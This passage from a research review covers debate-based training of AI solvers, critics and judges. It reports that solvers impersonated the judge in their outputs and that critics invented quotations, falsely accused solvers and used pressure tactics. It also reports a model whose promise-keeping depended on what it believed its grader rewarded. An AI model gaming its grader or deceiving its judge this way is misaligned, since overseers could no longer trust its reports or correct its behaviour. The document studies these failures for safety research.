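TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right answers that it rejects. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose a judge sees 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones. At first it accepts 63 of the right answers and 9 of the wrong ones, which gives a coefficient of 0.61. Later it accepts 68 of the right answers and 24 of the wrong ones, and the coefficient falls to 0.29. The judge's accuracy falls only from 84% to 74%, because it still accepts most of the right answers, which are the majority.

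In the runs without a critic, this coefficient fell steadily. The solver began inserting comments written as if by the judge or an opponent. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The solver also declared some problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer and the solver did not start impersonating the judge or an opponent, although it still took unjustified shortcuts.

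The critic may not be the only cause of this stability. The researchers cut the learning rate by three quarters in the runs with a critic, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. Slower learning could have delayed the hacking. The long plateau after accuracy stopped rising is evidence against this explanation, but a run without a critic at the same learning rate would have tested it directly.

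Kenton and colleagues also tried two ways of protecting the judge that didn't use a critic. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions led to faster hacking, and making the solver write numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy.

Another experiment used a weakened version of the judge, with its reasoning switched off and its reply limited to fewer than fifty words. The solver exploited this judge faster, and a critic helped less than it did with the normal judge. Letting the solver reply to the criticism brought accuracy almost back to the level of the normal judge with a critic. This reply had made no difference with the normal judge, so extra rounds may be worthwhile mainly when the judge is weak.

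Even when the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, training with a critic brought its peak accuracy to about the usual level, because correct solutions received higher rewards. This is only partly reassuring, since a model that had acquired a harmful goal in training might be harder to correct than one following a prompt.

### When the critic exploits the judge

The critic can also learn to exploit the judge. In early runs without word limits, its responses grew longer and it soon won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post with the same title as the paper, report that the solver's accuracy collapsed in these runs. Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads to judge hacking by default, unless developers restrict the players. They limited the critic to between 50 and 150 words, which kept training stable but left less room to explain a subtle error.

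Even with these limits, the critic learned to object to nearly every solution, because its reward was higher whenever the judge rejected one. The standard prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, which it did often early in training but rarely by the end. It sometimes identified a real gap in the argument and sometimes quibbled about the wording of the problem. Against the weakened judge, it often invented quotations or falsely accused the solver of misreading the question. Its objections therefore gave the judge little evidence that a solution was wrong, unlike those of the critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiment, which were free to agree.

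Wells and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in a similar experiment. Their solver became more accurate during training, but the critic learned to win with spurious criticisms, often in harsh and emotional language. As a result, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
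| Weaker judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Problems | Competition problems with much room for improvement | Easier set that the model had largely mastered |
| Length limits | 50 to 150 words for criticisms | 768 tokens for reasoning |
| Solver's accuracy | Rose, then held | Rose |
| Judge's reliability | Stable for most of training | Fell |

Kenton and colleagues point to the difference in problems as an explanation. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of the problems it was given, so they had to weaken it by limiting its reasoning. Their tight word limit on criticisms is another plausible explanation, since Kenton and colleagues' critic had no such limit and exploited the judge. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which factor mattered most.

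A solver can improve while its judge gets worse, probably because the solver learns from the difference in reward between right and wrong answers. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, a difference of 40 points. If a harsh critic lowers these rates to 50% and 10%, the judge rejects half of the right answers, but the difference is still 40 points. If the critic persuades the judge nearly every time, both rates approach zero and the solver has nothing left to learn from. This may have happened in the DeepMind runs without word limits.

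Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some dishonesty from the critic because developers would keep only the solver's first answer after training and discard the criticisms. A misleading critic therefore does no harm as long as the solver becomes more accurate. But they worry about the critic's bold type, capital letters and demands for a verdict, because the limits needed to control these tactics may also suppress useful criticism. They expect that a model trained hard enough will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training process prevents it.

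The difficulty seems to lie partly in the judge. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when Kenton and colleagues rewarded it for classifying them correctly, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict.

Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training. In Kenton and colleagues' early tests, an untrained critic was no better than no critic. They cite Gould and colleagues (2026), who simulated training by selecting the best of many responses. In that study, a critic helped, but optimising it added little.

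### What carries over to new situations?

Learning to convince a judge may generalise more easily than learning mathematics. When Kenton and colleagues trained solvers on only a fifth of the problems, the one that learned from true answers lost more performance on new problems than the one that learned from the judge. They suggest this is because a judge makes similar errors on every problem, whereas each mathematical skill helps with only some. A trick that works on a few training problems could therefore work on many others.

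In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) argue that selecting for persuasion can help a model generalise. They left the model's weights unchanged and evolved prompts that described debating strategies for questions about hidden stories. One version kept the strategies that won debates, and the other kept those that helped the judge find the right answer. With the strategies selected for persuasion, the gap between training and test performance was up to 13.94% smaller, and the judge was often at least as accurate on the test questions. The clearest gains came from very small question sets, where selecting for correct answers can easily overfit. In the last two rounds of one run, however, deceptive strategies overtook rational ones, and the researchers advise against optimising for persuasion alone.

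A model may also learn to look for what its grader rewards, beyond exploiting one judge's errors. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They trained some copies of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and company leaders wanted honesty, and other copies on documents in which these preferences were swapped. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a tool that it needed for its task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. The figures for an earlier version were 40% and 24%.

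These results show that the late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward. Such a model could score well on honesty in training and still behave differently where it expects no grading. Because the researchers did not compare different kinds of graders, the results do not show that a model judge caused the change.
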